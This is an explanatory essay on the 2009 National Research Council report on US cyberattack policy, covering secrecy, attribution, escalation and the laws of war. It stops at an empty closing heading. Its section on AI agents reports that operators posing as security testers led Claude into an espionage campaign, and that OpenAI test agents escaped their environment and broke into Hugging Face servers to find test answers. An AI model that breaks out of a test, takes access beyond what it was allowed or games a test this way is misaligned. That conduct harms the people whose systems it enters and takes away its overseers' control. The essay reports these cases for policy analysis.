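# The 2009 National Research Council report on cyberattack as a template for thinking about AI weapons

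## What was the 2009 report, and why did it object to secrecy?

In April 2009 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science and technology, released *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack Capabilities* (Owens, Dam and Lin, 2009), a long study of cyberattack as an instrument of American policy. Much had been written publicly about how the United States might protect its own computers, but very little about how it might attack somebody else's, which officials rarely mentioned in the open. The study aimed to give discussion of such attacks a common base of facts and vocabulary, and its co-chairs thought this educational purpose was its most important. Cyberattack was a new and cheap weapon, made of software and kept largely secret. Much of that description also fits military AI, which makes the 2009 report a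 possible model for thinking about AI weapons.

The committee had fourteen members. William Owens, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Kenneth Dam, a lawyer and former deputy secretary of state, co-chaired it. Herbert Lin directed the study. The members included a former director of the National Security Agency (William Studeman), one of the Internet's early architects (David Clark), a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb (Richard Garwin) and a Harvard law professor (Jack Goldsmith). The MacArthur Foundation, Microsoft and the Council itself paid for the work. The committee first met in July 2006 and held five more meetings. The early meetings were mostly for briefings. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work had shaped nuclear strategy, briefed the committee on deterrence.

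The committee received no classified information. In the report's technical chapter, the members warned that they had no specific knowledge of American capabilities and that every reference to them was hypothetical. Their examples involve two invented countries, Zendia and Ruritania. The committee still inferred that American capabilities had to be at least as good as those of criminals, who had already carried out sophisticated attacks with far less money than the government had. The members also conceded that agencies might already be carrying out some of their recommendations in secret, without the committee's knowledge.

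### Attack and espionage

*Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of the National Academies' report, defines a cyberattack as a deliberate action to alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade or destroy an adversary's computer systems or networks, or the information and programs in them. Cyberexploitation is the penetration of such systems to take information out, preferably without the owner noticing. Wiping a hard disk is therefore a cyberattack, while copying its files is cyberexploitation, or spying. The definition of cyberattack depends on the method used, not the scale, so it can cover both a prank and a national blackout but excludes physical attacks such as smashing a server with a sledgehammer.

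Owens, Dam and Lin explain in a summary booklet that spying on a computer system and attacking it require the same three things. The first is a vulnerability, which may be a flaw in software or hardware, a careless configuration, or an employee whom someone can trick or blackmail. The second is access to that vulnerability, either remotely over a network or close at hand, for instance by tampering with equipment in the supply chain. The third is a payload, meaning what the intruder's code does once inside. Only the payload differs between spying and attack, so a victim who finds a stranger's code on a military network may be unable to tell which it is for. An intruder who has kept a channel open can also switch from one to the other by sending a new payload.

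Loose language made the confusion worse. In 2008 Representative Frank Wolf told the House that an "attack" from within China had compromised four computers in his office, an incident that the committee classed as espionage. The label matters because most nations spy on friends and rivals without going to war over it, whereas calling an incident an attack suggests an immediate right to hit back.

The committee says that cyber weapons differ from bombs and missiles in four ways. Their users can stay anonymous and plausibly deny an attack, which makes the weapons suited to covert operations and to provoking a fight between two other parties. Their results are uncertain, because small details of how a target is set up can decide the outcome. An attack may take anywhere from tenths of a second to years, and may affect one building or the whole world. Finally, anyone can get these weapons, from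 governments to disaffected teenagers.

The committee qualified most of this. A weapon written for one machine with a known serial number can be predictable, some tools work only once or a few times, and particular targets can be very hard to hit. More importantly, the committee argued that the damage usually lies beyond the computer. An attack on the machine that controls a power generator matters because the generator may burn out, and it cannot be restored from a backup. Officials who think of cyberattack as temporary, reversible and harmless to people are considering only the effects on the computer. The committee's legal test starts from the same observation and judges an attack by its effects.

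### The twelve recommendations

To explain why such a weapon needs a policy, the committee compared it with arming the police. A government that only hands out bulletproof vests faces few hard choices. Once it gives officers guns, it has to settle their training, the rules on when to shoot, who can grant permission, how to recognise a legitimate target, and who is liable when a shooting goes wrong. More generally, the committee thought any technology needs four things before a government can soundly use it as an instrument of policy: a working capability, guidance on when to use it, a mechanism for deciding each case, and oversight to check that practice follows the guidance. Institutions have to supply the last three, and they almost always do so after engineers have supplied the capability.

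Most of the recommendations are attempts to catch up. They come in four groups:

- On public debate, the committee asked for a public national policy on cyberattack covering all the relevant departments (1), a broad unclassified debate (2) and a search for common ground with other nations (3).
- On decisions, it asked for a clear, transparent and inclusive structure for deciding how, when and why to attack (4), and for a periodic accounting of American cyberattacks to senior officials and to the appropriate leaders and committees of Congress (5).
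- On capabilities and policy, it wanted officials to weigh indirect as well as direct effects (6), to apply the principles of the law of armed conflict even short of war (7), to maintain and acquire effective cyberattack capabilities (8), to train enough people (9), and to consider a government-based structure that could give private victims immediate relief (10).
- On knowledge, it wanted the government to run high-level wargames (11), and foundations and government funders to support academic research (12).

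The committee addressed nearly all of these recommendations to "the U.S. government" at large. It knew that a basic rule of policy advice is to name who should act, but it had looked for the right body and found none.

### The argument about secrecy

The committee objected to how much the government had classified. The secrecy covered virtually the whole topic, including policy, and caused several kinds of harm.

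Outside government, hardly anyone understood either the usefulness of cyberattack or its dangers. Independent researchers had contributed to policy on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for fifty years, but they had little information about cyberattack. Understanding was not much better inside government. The Defense Department had scattered its programmes across many budget lines, so even people with the right clearances might not see all of them, and effective congressional oversight hardly reached beyond a few members of the relevant committees. Officers arrived in cyberattack jobs without any background because they had no "need to know" in their previous posts, and military colleges could not teach the subject meaningfully. Engineers working on unclassified defences learned nothing from the people who planned attacks. Even harmless facts stopped circulating, because people who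 heard them in a classified setting had to treat them as secret until certain they were not, and it was safer to say nothing.

The committee's main conclusion from this was that narrow or short-term interests are more likely to shape a policy when few people can examine it. It also worried that a government that has not debated its policy in calm conditions will write one hastily during a crisis and may find it difficult to reverse afterwards.

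Cyberattack also attracts less attention than other weapons. Congress asserts itself most when American troops are in danger, and a cyberattack puts hardly any at risk. Leaders who don't expect to be caught may intervene where they would otherwise have held back. The committee's argument is plausible, but it is about what secrecy makes likely. The committee cited no policy that secrecy had damaged, and would have had trouble finding one without access to classified material. The law professor Ashley Deeks has since made a related argument about secrecy and AI.

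Many cyber weapons work only while the target is unaware of the flaw they exploit, because the owner of a network can fix a flaw once they learn of it. The committee accepted that some things have to stay secret: American interest in a specific attack technology, fragile operational details such as an agent in place or a particular vulnerability, and the capabilities and intentions of specific adversaries. The government can protect all of these and still discuss whether the weapons are for fighting or deterring, when the United States would use them, which laws apply, and how a cyberconflict would end. For example, the National Military Strategy of 2004 had indicated that the United States might answer some large cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. The committee wanted to know whether this was still the policy, which the government could say without endangering any agent.

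Some information is hard to classify as either policy or operational detail. US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for military cyberattack, had authority to strike back at computers that were impairing military missions. The committee knew the threshold for striking back but not how far down the chain of command the authority ran. Who may launch a weapon is plainly a matter of policy, but an adversary planning to provoke a mistake would also want to know it.

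The committee took the nuclear debate as its model. The co-chairs recalled that fifty years earlier, nuclear policy had been as closed as cyber policy was in 2009. Then Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, asked in print what it might mean to fight a nuclear war. A large body of work outside government followed and influenced policy, while bomb designs stayed secret. The precedent supports the committee's central claim that a country can debate strategy openly without publishing its weapon designs.

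The comparison is weaker in other respects. Kahn's readers knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, that it had used two of them, and roughly what they did. In 2009 the government acknowledged little more than an interest in cyberattack. Kahn also worked at a think tank that the Air Force funded, so the open debate began with someone who had close ties to the military. But secrecy was less useful for cyberattack, because the basic tools were available everywhere, while a few governments could hope to keep bomb designs to themselves.

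### Open debate and more weapons

The committee wanted the country to debate whether and how to use cyberattack, but it also wanted the government to keep buying cyber weapons during the debate. It thought that giving up cyberattack in all circumstances would be unwise, that the weapons might strengthen deterrence (though it doubted how far), and that knowledge of them would help defenders. It also expected some states and groups to ignore any agreement to restrict the weapons. The committee acknowledged that large procurement programmes become hard to stop, but argued that cyber weapons are cheap, so a later government could easily cut back.

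There is no contradiction here, since a government can publish its policy and hide its tools. The weak point is the argument from low cost. In discussing oversight, the committee observed that budgets for cyberattack were probably small next to those for major weapons, and it gave this as one reason the activity was hard to see. A cheap weapon is easy to cancel, but it is also easy to build without anybody asking questions. Because the committee did not make acquisition conditional on a settled policy, its advice would not slow development while the institutions caught up. In SC Magazine's *National Academy of Sciences says U.S. needs cyberattack plan*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) stated the minimum requirement, which is that someone has to authorise the weapon's use if it is a weapon like any other.

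The first evidence came on 29 May 2009, before the final volume was printed, when the Obama White House released a review of cybersecurity policy that Owens and colleagues called "essentially silent on the offensive dimension". On 23 June Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command.

### From 2009 to 2026

President Obama set rules for cyber operations in a secret order, Presidential Policy Directive 20, in October 2012. The public could read it only because Edward Snowden leaked it and the *Guardian* published it the following June. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, also classified, which gave the Pentagon more freedom to approve operations. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the American posture before 2018 as defensive. That description fits the government's declared policy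 better than its conduct, since by 2012 reporters had tied the United States to Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. The government did create the decision-making structure the committee wanted (recommendation 4), but without the transparency.

Congress went further towards the committee's position. The defence authorisation act for 2013 required quarterly briefings to the armed services committees on offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations. The act for 2018 added written notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. The committee had asked for a timescale no longer than that of the War Powers Resolution, which also allows 48 hours to report that troops have entered hostilities. Congress therefore largely met recommendation 5 for the armed forces. Its members receive this information in secret, which is consistent with the recommendation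 because the committee had expected the accounting to be highly classified.

The act for 2019 addressed the boundary between covert action and "traditional military activity", which the committee had warned would cause trouble. American law requires a presidential finding and a report to Congress for covert action, but exempts traditional military activity. Congress declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace could count as traditional military activity. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, traces the present posture to authorities granted in 2018, Otto (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber chief*.

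By 2026 the government talked freely about offence. In March the White House published a seven-page cyber strategy, summarised in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). According to The Record, it stated outright the intention to use offensive as well as defensive capabilities against adversaries. In April Sutton (2026) gave unclassified testimony to the House on Cyber Command. In May the national counterterrorism strategy included offensive cyber operations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026). In September the FBI published its first public cyber strategy. Matishak's *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* (2026) notes that the 17-page document has no classified annex, whereas the bureau had kept earlier versions classified or left them largely to individual units.

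This is real but partial progress since 2009 on a public policy and an open debate (recommendations 1 and 2). CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* complains that the White House document contains many statements of intent and very little on how to carry them out, and that much of the implementation plan is classified. The strategy covers everything from regulation to the workforce in seven pages, which leaves little room for the committee's questions about when the United States would attack and how it would stop.

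Officials can also talk about an operation without accounting for it. After American forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, President Trump said that a cyberattack had caused the power cuts during the raid. Experts told CyberScoop, Otto's publication, that cyber operations may have played a part but that the visible physical strikes could explain the outages on their own. Outsiders cannot determine whether a cyberattack caused them. The committee had in mind an account that would record the attack's target, outcome and difficulties, compare its actual value with its expected value, and go to at least some members of Congress.

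The government has most clearly followed the recommendation to keep acquiring capabilities (8), and its demand for them has grown. Sutton said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". This suggests that the call for enough trained people (9) remains unmet, although a Cyber Command summary published by the Senate Armed Services Committee describes an overhaul of how the military builds its cyber forces. Research funding (12) arrived in 2014, when the Hewlett Foundation gave $45 million to Stanford, MIT and Berkeley for work on cyber policy. The senior-level wargames (11) are hard to judge from outside.

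The results on common ground with other nations (3) are mixed. A United Nations expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed on voluntary norms in 2015. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran and the Threats That Matter Most* finds no framework in the 2026 strategy for working even with allies, although offensive operations require their access and coordination.

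Private victims (10) waited longest for action. Some members of the committee wanted companies under attack to be able to strike back, subject to regulation, while others thought it a serious mistake to erode the government's legal monopoly on cyber violence. In August 2026 President Trump chose something in between. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted American companies may spy on and attack foreign criminal groups online, on the government's behalf and under its control. Businesses can pass information about threats to these companies, which can then propose operations. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the programme and must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to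 a use of force under international law. It is doubtful that help on these terms would come fast enough to count as immediate relief. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in October the administration had still not settled how to pay the companies or what legal protection they would have.

The memorandum describes who decides much more clearly than anything presidents have chosen to publish about military cyber operations, although the procedures for choosing targets must conform to a classified annex. Its reporting requirements are weaker than those Congress secured from the Pentagon. The two directors must report on the programme to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director within 180 days, and yearly after that. The published text requires no report to Congress, and the quarterly briefings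 and 48-hour notices apply only to the military.

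## Can attackers be identified and escalation controlled?

A company or government that wants to hit back has to know who attacked it. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations*, the report's technical chapter, describes two ways to find out. Technical attribution relies on the clues an attack leaves on computers and networks. All-source attribution adds whatever else a government knows, such as informants' reports, intercepted messages and the state of relations with the suspect, and it produces a judgment rather than proof.

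Technical clues usually lead to a machine. Suppose investigators are sure that an attack on American government computers came from a particular computer in Zendia, a country the committee invented. Zendia's leaders may have ordered the attack, or junior officials may have launched it without telling them. Private citizens may have acted while the government tolerated it, or the government may have used a criminal gang. Someone outside Zendia may also have taken over the computer, in which case Zendia is a bystander. In February 1998, intrusions into American military networks looked as if they might come from Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an Israeli.

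Tracing a cyberattack to its source takes time. An attacker can use one hijacked computer to hijack the next, so the chain back to the attacker may be long, and the attacker can plant evidence along it that incriminates somebody else. By the time investigators reach the end, the attacker may have left. Automating the search would speed it up but would probably also produce more mistakes. A former Justice Department official described some colleagues to the committee as "often wrong, but never in doubt". They had been highly confident about an attack's source, intent and scope, and wrong about all three.

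The committee's chapter on conflict calls the attribution problem "perhaps insoluble", while its technical chapter says the case is not as hopeless as people often portray it. The first judgment fits technical attribution, especially when an answer is needed quickly. All-source attribution can succeed, though perhaps too late to stop an attack. In the preface, Owens and colleagues admitted that a "genuine breakthrough" in technology for identifying attackers precisely and without their cooperation would affect several findings. The findings on deterrence are the most likely to be affected.

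### Why deterrence looked weak

Deterrence by retaliation threatens an enemy with losses greater than its gains. In *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, the ninth chapter of the National Academies report, the committee doubted that cyber weapons could make such a threat credible. The victim has to know whom to punish. It also has to find computers whose loss would hurt that enemy, and a country that depends little on information technology has few of them. The most valuable targets are likely to be well protected. Because the attacker chooses when to strike, it can also rearrange its defences just beforehand, making the victim's intelligence about them useless for a while.

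Terrorists and criminals are harder still to deter. They own few computers worth attacking, and some hackers would welcome a counterattack as a challenge.

Deterrence by defence means persuading an enemy that an attack will fail. Better security makes particular targets harder to hit, but decades of experience had shown how difficult it is to raise security across a whole society. The United States also could not expect to disarm an attacker beforehand, because replacement weapons are easy to get. A victim could still answer a cyberattack with missiles, but only if it could identify the attacker. Missiles would give it more targets to threaten but risk a larger war.

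### Ruritania and Zendia

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first. Missile submarines give nuclear powers some of this stability, because an enemy cannot destroy them in a first strike and they can always retaliate. The committee used two fictional countries, Ruritania and Zendia, to ask whether similar stability is possible with cyber weapons.

Suppose Ruritania believes that Zendia is about to launch a cyberattack, and considers striking first. Striking first would achieve little, because Zendia's weapons are software, which it can copy and keep anywhere, including on computers in other countries. At best, Ruritania might keep Zendia's skilled staff busy for a while. Ruritania is also unlikely to know that an attack is coming, since outsiders can see almost nothing of the preparations.

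If Zendia is preparing a physical invasion, however, Ruritania has a reason to strike first. It can photograph troops on the move, and a cyberattack on Zendia's logistics or communications might delay them, even though it cannot destroy Zendia's cyber weapons. Cyber weapons may therefore be fairly stable when states fear only each other's cyber weapons, but destabilising when a conventional war is close.

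A state may also strike early because the target could fix the flaw its weapon depends on, a reason the chapter does not pursue. A state that has spent months getting into an enemy's network could lose its access at any time, so in a crisis it may prefer to use the weapon while it still works.

### How a conflict grows by mistake

Herbert Lin, the study director, developed the chapter's ideas in a 2012 article, *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*. He separated deliberate escalation from three kinds that can surprise the people in charge. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side does something it considers minor but the other side considers major. Accidental escalation happens when an operation has effects that nobody ordered, such as when a weapon hits the wrong target. Catalytic escalation happens when a third party tricks two others into fighting.

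Inadvertent escalation is a particular danger in cyberspace because signals are hard to read. A government may intend a small cyberattack as a warning, but criminals and teenage hackers attack its rival's networks every day, and the rival has to distinguish the warning from those attacks. The government can claim responsibility, but a rival that distrusts it may not believe the claim. The two sides may also disagree about when hostilities began. If the United States plants dormant code in a military system in the fictional country of Zendia, Americans may think the attack begins only when they activate the code, while Zendia may regard the planting as the attack.

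Leaders also feel pressure to act before they know how much damage they have suffered. Without that knowledge, they cannot choose a proportionate response and may assume the worst. The press can add to the pressure. In one of the committee's scenarios, American newspapers report 300 Zendian "cyberattacks" that were all actually espionage, and the public demands a response.

"Patriotic hackers" are private citizens who attack a foreign country during a dispute. Their victims are likely to blame the hackers' government, which may not control them. A government can also hide its own attacks by blaming them on patriotic hackers, even if none exist.

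Someone who wants to start a war between Zendia and Ruritania can attack one of them, or both, and leave evidence that points to the other. This is more likely to work when relations are already bad, because each government will be inclined to believe the evidence.

To end a cyberconflict, each side would have to remove the code it had planted or tell the other where to find it, and neither would have much reason to believe the other. The committee concluded that an attacker must keep control of such code and track where it is, and that fully autonomous software agents are inconsistent with this requirement.

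The committee labeled all of this speculation in the chapter's title and said it meant to raise questions, not answer them. It had hardly any cases to work from, but researchers have since had many more.

### What happened to attribution

The expected breakthrough did not come, but governments became much more willing to name attackers. In December 2014, the United States publicly blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures, less than a month after it came to light. NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, and the United States and Britain blamed Russia the following February. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code planted to implicate North Korea, but investigators traced it to Russia.

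In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan criticised the habit of treating attribution as a technical problem that is either solvable or not. They described it as a process of reducing uncertainty, in which the result depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the political stakes. According to Lin's 2012 article, attribution is hard when the attacker uses unfamiliar techniques, makes no technical mistakes, keeps perfect secrecy and has no obvious motive, and when an immediate response is needed. If most of these conditions hold, attribution is virtually impossible, but Lin thought they rarely all occur together.

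Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, added that the attacker cannot be confident of staying hidden. A serious risk of discovery is enough for deterrence, even without perfect attribution. This corrects the 2009 chapter, which looked mainly at the victim's uncertainty.

Patriotic hackers still make it hard to establish who is responsible for an attack. *From Protest to Power Plant* (2025) describes politically motivated hackers whose aims increasingly match those of a state. Some now target the systems that run physical infrastructure, so their attacks could do more than deface websites.

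### Does cyberconflict escalate?

The record on escalation is more reassuring than the chapter. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, reviewed the evidence and found that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with military force. The nearest case they knew of was in 2019, when Israel bombed a building that Hamas hackers were using, but Hamas is not a state, and an Israeli warning had emptied the building. The finding is more convincing because Healey and Jervis usually side with the pessimists.

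Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected cyber incidents between rival states and examined how victims responded. Rivals tended to respond only to less serious incidents, usually in kind, and tried to stop the intrusion without trying to escalate.

In a survey by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same impact. This complicates the committee's principle of judging an attack by its effects, since the public seems to care a good deal about the weapon.

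Schneider also studied American strategic wargames from 2011 to 2016, in which experienced players managed an international crisis that included cyberattacks. The players seldom responded to a cyberattack with force, and mostly held back their own cyber weapons until conventional fighting had begun. Their restraint came partly from a fear of escalation, so the games do not show that they thought these weapons safe. Valeriano and Jensen were more optimistic, concluding from their own simulations and surveys that cyber operations give great powers a way to send a signal and step back from a crisis.

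The clearest real example is from June 2019. Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off airstrikes that might have caused about 150 casualties. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan give more technical reasons for such restraint. Cyber weapons may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, their effects are often limited, and using one can reveal a vulnerability that the enemy then closes.

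Each piece of this evidence has a gap. The survey asked members of the public, who do not make these decisions. Wargame players do not have to live with the results. In 2019 neither government wanted a war, and a database of public incidents leaves out any retaliation that stayed secret. Healey and Jervis accept the overall finding, but think it holds only while the coming decades resemble the past few. They propose four mechanisms, and which one operates depends on how close the states are to war:

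- **Pressure release.** In relative peace, cyber operations give leaders something to do that does not kill anyone, and this calms disputes.
- **Spark.** States compete harder as their economies come to depend more on computers, and an incident that is reckless or mistaken starts a crisis.
- **Pull out the big guns.** A crisis more severe than those of recent decades leads states to use more dangerous cyber weapons, which they had held in reserve.
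- **Escalation inversion.** When war looks likely, the advantage of surprise gives each side a reason to attack first, and weapons that used to dampen a crisis now feed it.

The last of these is close to Ruritania's position as it watches Zendia's troops.

Healey and Jervis compared conditions at ten-year intervals from 1988 to 2018 to show that conflict within cyberspace is intensifying. The American military's central cyber force grew from nobody in 1988 to about 25 people in 1998, 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while incidents went from modest espionage to attacks on power grids. They argue that this was not only because there was more to attack, since states also took greater risks with old techniques. For example, campaign emails had been stolen before 2016, but that year Russia released the ones it stole to influence an election. The argument is reasonable, but headcount only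 measures capacity, and three decades of intensification without a war could equally support the optimists.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the kind of severe crisis that the earlier record lacked. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, and the attack also cut remote connections to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in May and did not respond with force. But Russia had already decided to invade, so we can learn little from this case about whether a cyberattack could push two undecided governments into war. That possibility remains the pessimists' best argument, and there is still hardly any evidence on it.

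### When AI agents carry out the attack

Most of this research concerns operations that people ran by hand. By 2025, AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing much of this work. The 2009 definitions also cover operations run by agents, because they depend on what an operation does to a computer system, not on whether a person or a program carries it out.

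Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators persuaded Anthropic's Claude model that it was doing legitimate security testing, and used it against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic called this a cyberattack, but in the committee's terms it was cyberexploitation.

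Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation and banned the accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic published evidence that an AI had done the work, such as request rates no person could reach, but none linking the operation to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to trust its attribution.

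The second case began without hostile intent. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. Its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. They had stopped and reconstructed the attack, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack.

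The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this publicly on 21 July. The models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, still unaware of its role, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Alerts on OpenAI's network on 19 July led it to investigate, and the two companies compared evidence the next day. Login credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used.

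Attribution therefore took about a week from the end of the intrusion, and the evidence was strong. It was quick because the responsible party came forward, but the breakthrough Owens and colleagues had in mind was attribution without the attacker's cooperation.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) argues that agents are not inherently more anonymous than human hackers, since they use the same networks and leave many of the same traces. But the evidence is split between the victim, who sees the attack but not the account behind it, and the company that supplies the model, which has a log of the account but does not know which of its many sessions is the attack. Investigators can combine this evidence by hand, but not fast enough if agents cause many incidents.

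They propose planting a marker where the agent will read it, such as an odd reference code in a support message, and asking the supplier to search its logs from a narrow period for that marker. An attacker can filter out odd codes, so they also designed markers made from information the agent needs for its task, which it cannot discard without doing the task worse. In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, the simple markers worked almost perfectly. The method identifies an account but not who controls it. It also requires an honest supplier and does not cover agents that run on the attacker's own hardware.

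So far AI has made attribution harder in some circumstances and easier in others. When an attacker rents a model from a cooperative company, the company can see how the model is used, and Anthropic's investigation began with such evidence. A state that runs its own model avoids this. AI may also make it harder to identify attackers by their characteristic tools. The 2025 operation relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a future in which confident attribution becomes impossible. The two documented cases don't yet support that prospect, but neither involved an attacker who ran a model in secret.

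Intent has become harder to establish. In all five explanations for the attack from Zendia, some person wanted it to happen, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings for AI-initiated operations on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. In the Hugging Face case, the system was OpenAI's and OpenAI had deployed it, but no one there had ordered the break-in.

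In Lin's terms this was an accident, and the two American companies involved ended up investigating it jointly. If the agents had belonged to one country's military and the servers to another's, the victim would have spent that week with good evidence of a skilled attack and no idea who was responsible. The agents' owner could not have reassured the victim, because for most of the week it did not know its agents were responsible. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to find out. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents misusing an internal system during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

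## Do the existing laws of war cover a new kind of weapon?

A government that knows who attacked it still has to determine how the law allows it to respond. Most of the relevant law is much older than the Internet. The Charter of the United Nations dates from 1945 and the main Geneva Conventions from 1949. *Legal and Ethical Perspectives on Cyberattack*, the legal chapter of the National Academies report, describes three views of how this law applies to cyber weapons.

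One view is that cyberweapons are like any other weapons and need no new legal analysis. An Air Force task force argued this when it briefed the committee. Another view is that they differ so much from bombs and missiles that states need new law. Some people add that it is easier to restrict a weapon before armed forces have built their doctrine and organisation around it. A third view is that the old principles still hold, but lawyers have to work out afresh how they apply.

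The committee came closest to the third view. It thought that much of the disagreement arose because "cyberattack" covers so many different acts, and that a clear legal analysis had to start by specifying an attack's scope and purpose.

### The effects-based test

The committee proposed judging a cyberattack mainly by its direct and indirect effects rather than by the kind of weapon used. The law should treat a cyberattack as an armed attack if a missile strike with the same effects would count as one. If its effects are no greater than those of economic sanctions or espionage, it is not a use of force.

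Before a war, two articles of the UN Charter matter most. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack". The committee presumed that an armed attack is a use of force with large-scale effects, so some uses of force fall short of it. It concluded in its findings that the victim of one of these lesser uses of force may not respond with force. But in the legal chapter, it acknowledged evidence on both sides and suggested that a small counterattack to stop an attack on a single system is probably lawful.

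To show where the lines might fall, the committee drew on Michael Schmitt, a law professor who had written on the question in 1999. As the National Academies' *Views on the Use of Force in Cyberspace*, an appendix to the report, explains, Schmitt counted an attack as armed force if the attacker meant it to cause injury or physical damage directly. Economic pressure was not force at all, and the threshold for a use of force lay somewhere between the two. Schmitt offered seven criteria for placing an attack:

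- **Severity:** how many people it kills and how much it destroys.
- **Immediacy:** whether the effects appear within minutes or only after weeks or months.
- **Directness:** whether the attack is the sole cause of the harm.
- **Invasiveness:** whether it violates the target's borders.
- **Measurability:** whether observers can quantify the damage at once.
- **Presumptive legitimacy:** whether it is the kind of act that only states may lawfully carry out, as with bombing.
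- **Responsibility:** whether a state openly accepts responsibility for it.

Schmitt applied them to two attacks launched in peacetime. In the first, the attackers disable an air traffic control system during bad weather, and an airliner crashes, killing many civilians. Nobody fired at the plane, but it would probably have survived if air traffic control had been working. The deaths are severe, obvious and close in time to the attack, so the attack is a use of force.

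In the second case, the attackers disrupt a university's network to delay military research in its laboratories. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The attackers hope to face a weaker enemy in some future battle, but whether they do depends on whether the researchers can regenerate their data and whether other laboratories are doing similar work. This attack is not a use of force. Both attacks disable computers over a network, so a rule based on the weapon would have to treat them alike.

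The criteria work less well when an attacker denies its role, which is easy to do with these weapons. Under the responsibility criterion, bringing down the airliner looks less like a use of force if the state denies doing it, even though just as many people have died.

### Fighting a war with cyber weapons

Once a war has begun, other principles govern each attack, regardless of who started the war. Military necessity limits targets to those that contribute to the enemy's war effort or whose loss would bring a military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the foreseeable harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military advantage. Distinction requires forces to make reasonable efforts to tell military targets from civilian ones, and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

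Suppose a power grid supplies both Zendia's army and its cities. The grid can be a lawful target if the army relies on it heavily. Bombing the control centres and a cyberattack would both cut the army's power, but bombing might leave civilians without electricity long after the war, while a cyberattack might allow engineers to restore it much sooner. The cyberattack is therefore more likely to be proportionate, and the committee thought the law might even require a commander to choose it.

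This assumes that the attacker can predict what the cyberattack will do. If an attack on a telephone exchange will foreseeably kill patients in a hospital that depends on it, those deaths count in judging whether the attack is proportionate. But commanders may have no experience from which to estimate the effects, or even how uncertain they are. The committee had no method for such cases, but it warned that ignoring a risk because nobody can estimate it amounts to giving it a weight of zero. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that legal reviews of cyber operations in the Kosovo war had been very challenging, partly because of possible unintended effects.

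Distinction is difficult because a computer does not look military or civilian in the way a tank or a bus does. An attacker may know a computer's network address but not where it is or what it does. A program that spreads to any machine it can reach, like the Morris worm of 1988, might be unlawful because it hits military and civilian machines alike.

It is also hard to say who is taking part in the fighting. One civilian may publish a flaw in widely used software, and a contractor may then find that flaw in a Zendian system. Another civilian may plant code there, and another may dictate the final commands to an officer. At some point in this series a civilian loses legal protection from attack, but the committee did not settle where.

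### Where the committee found the law wanting

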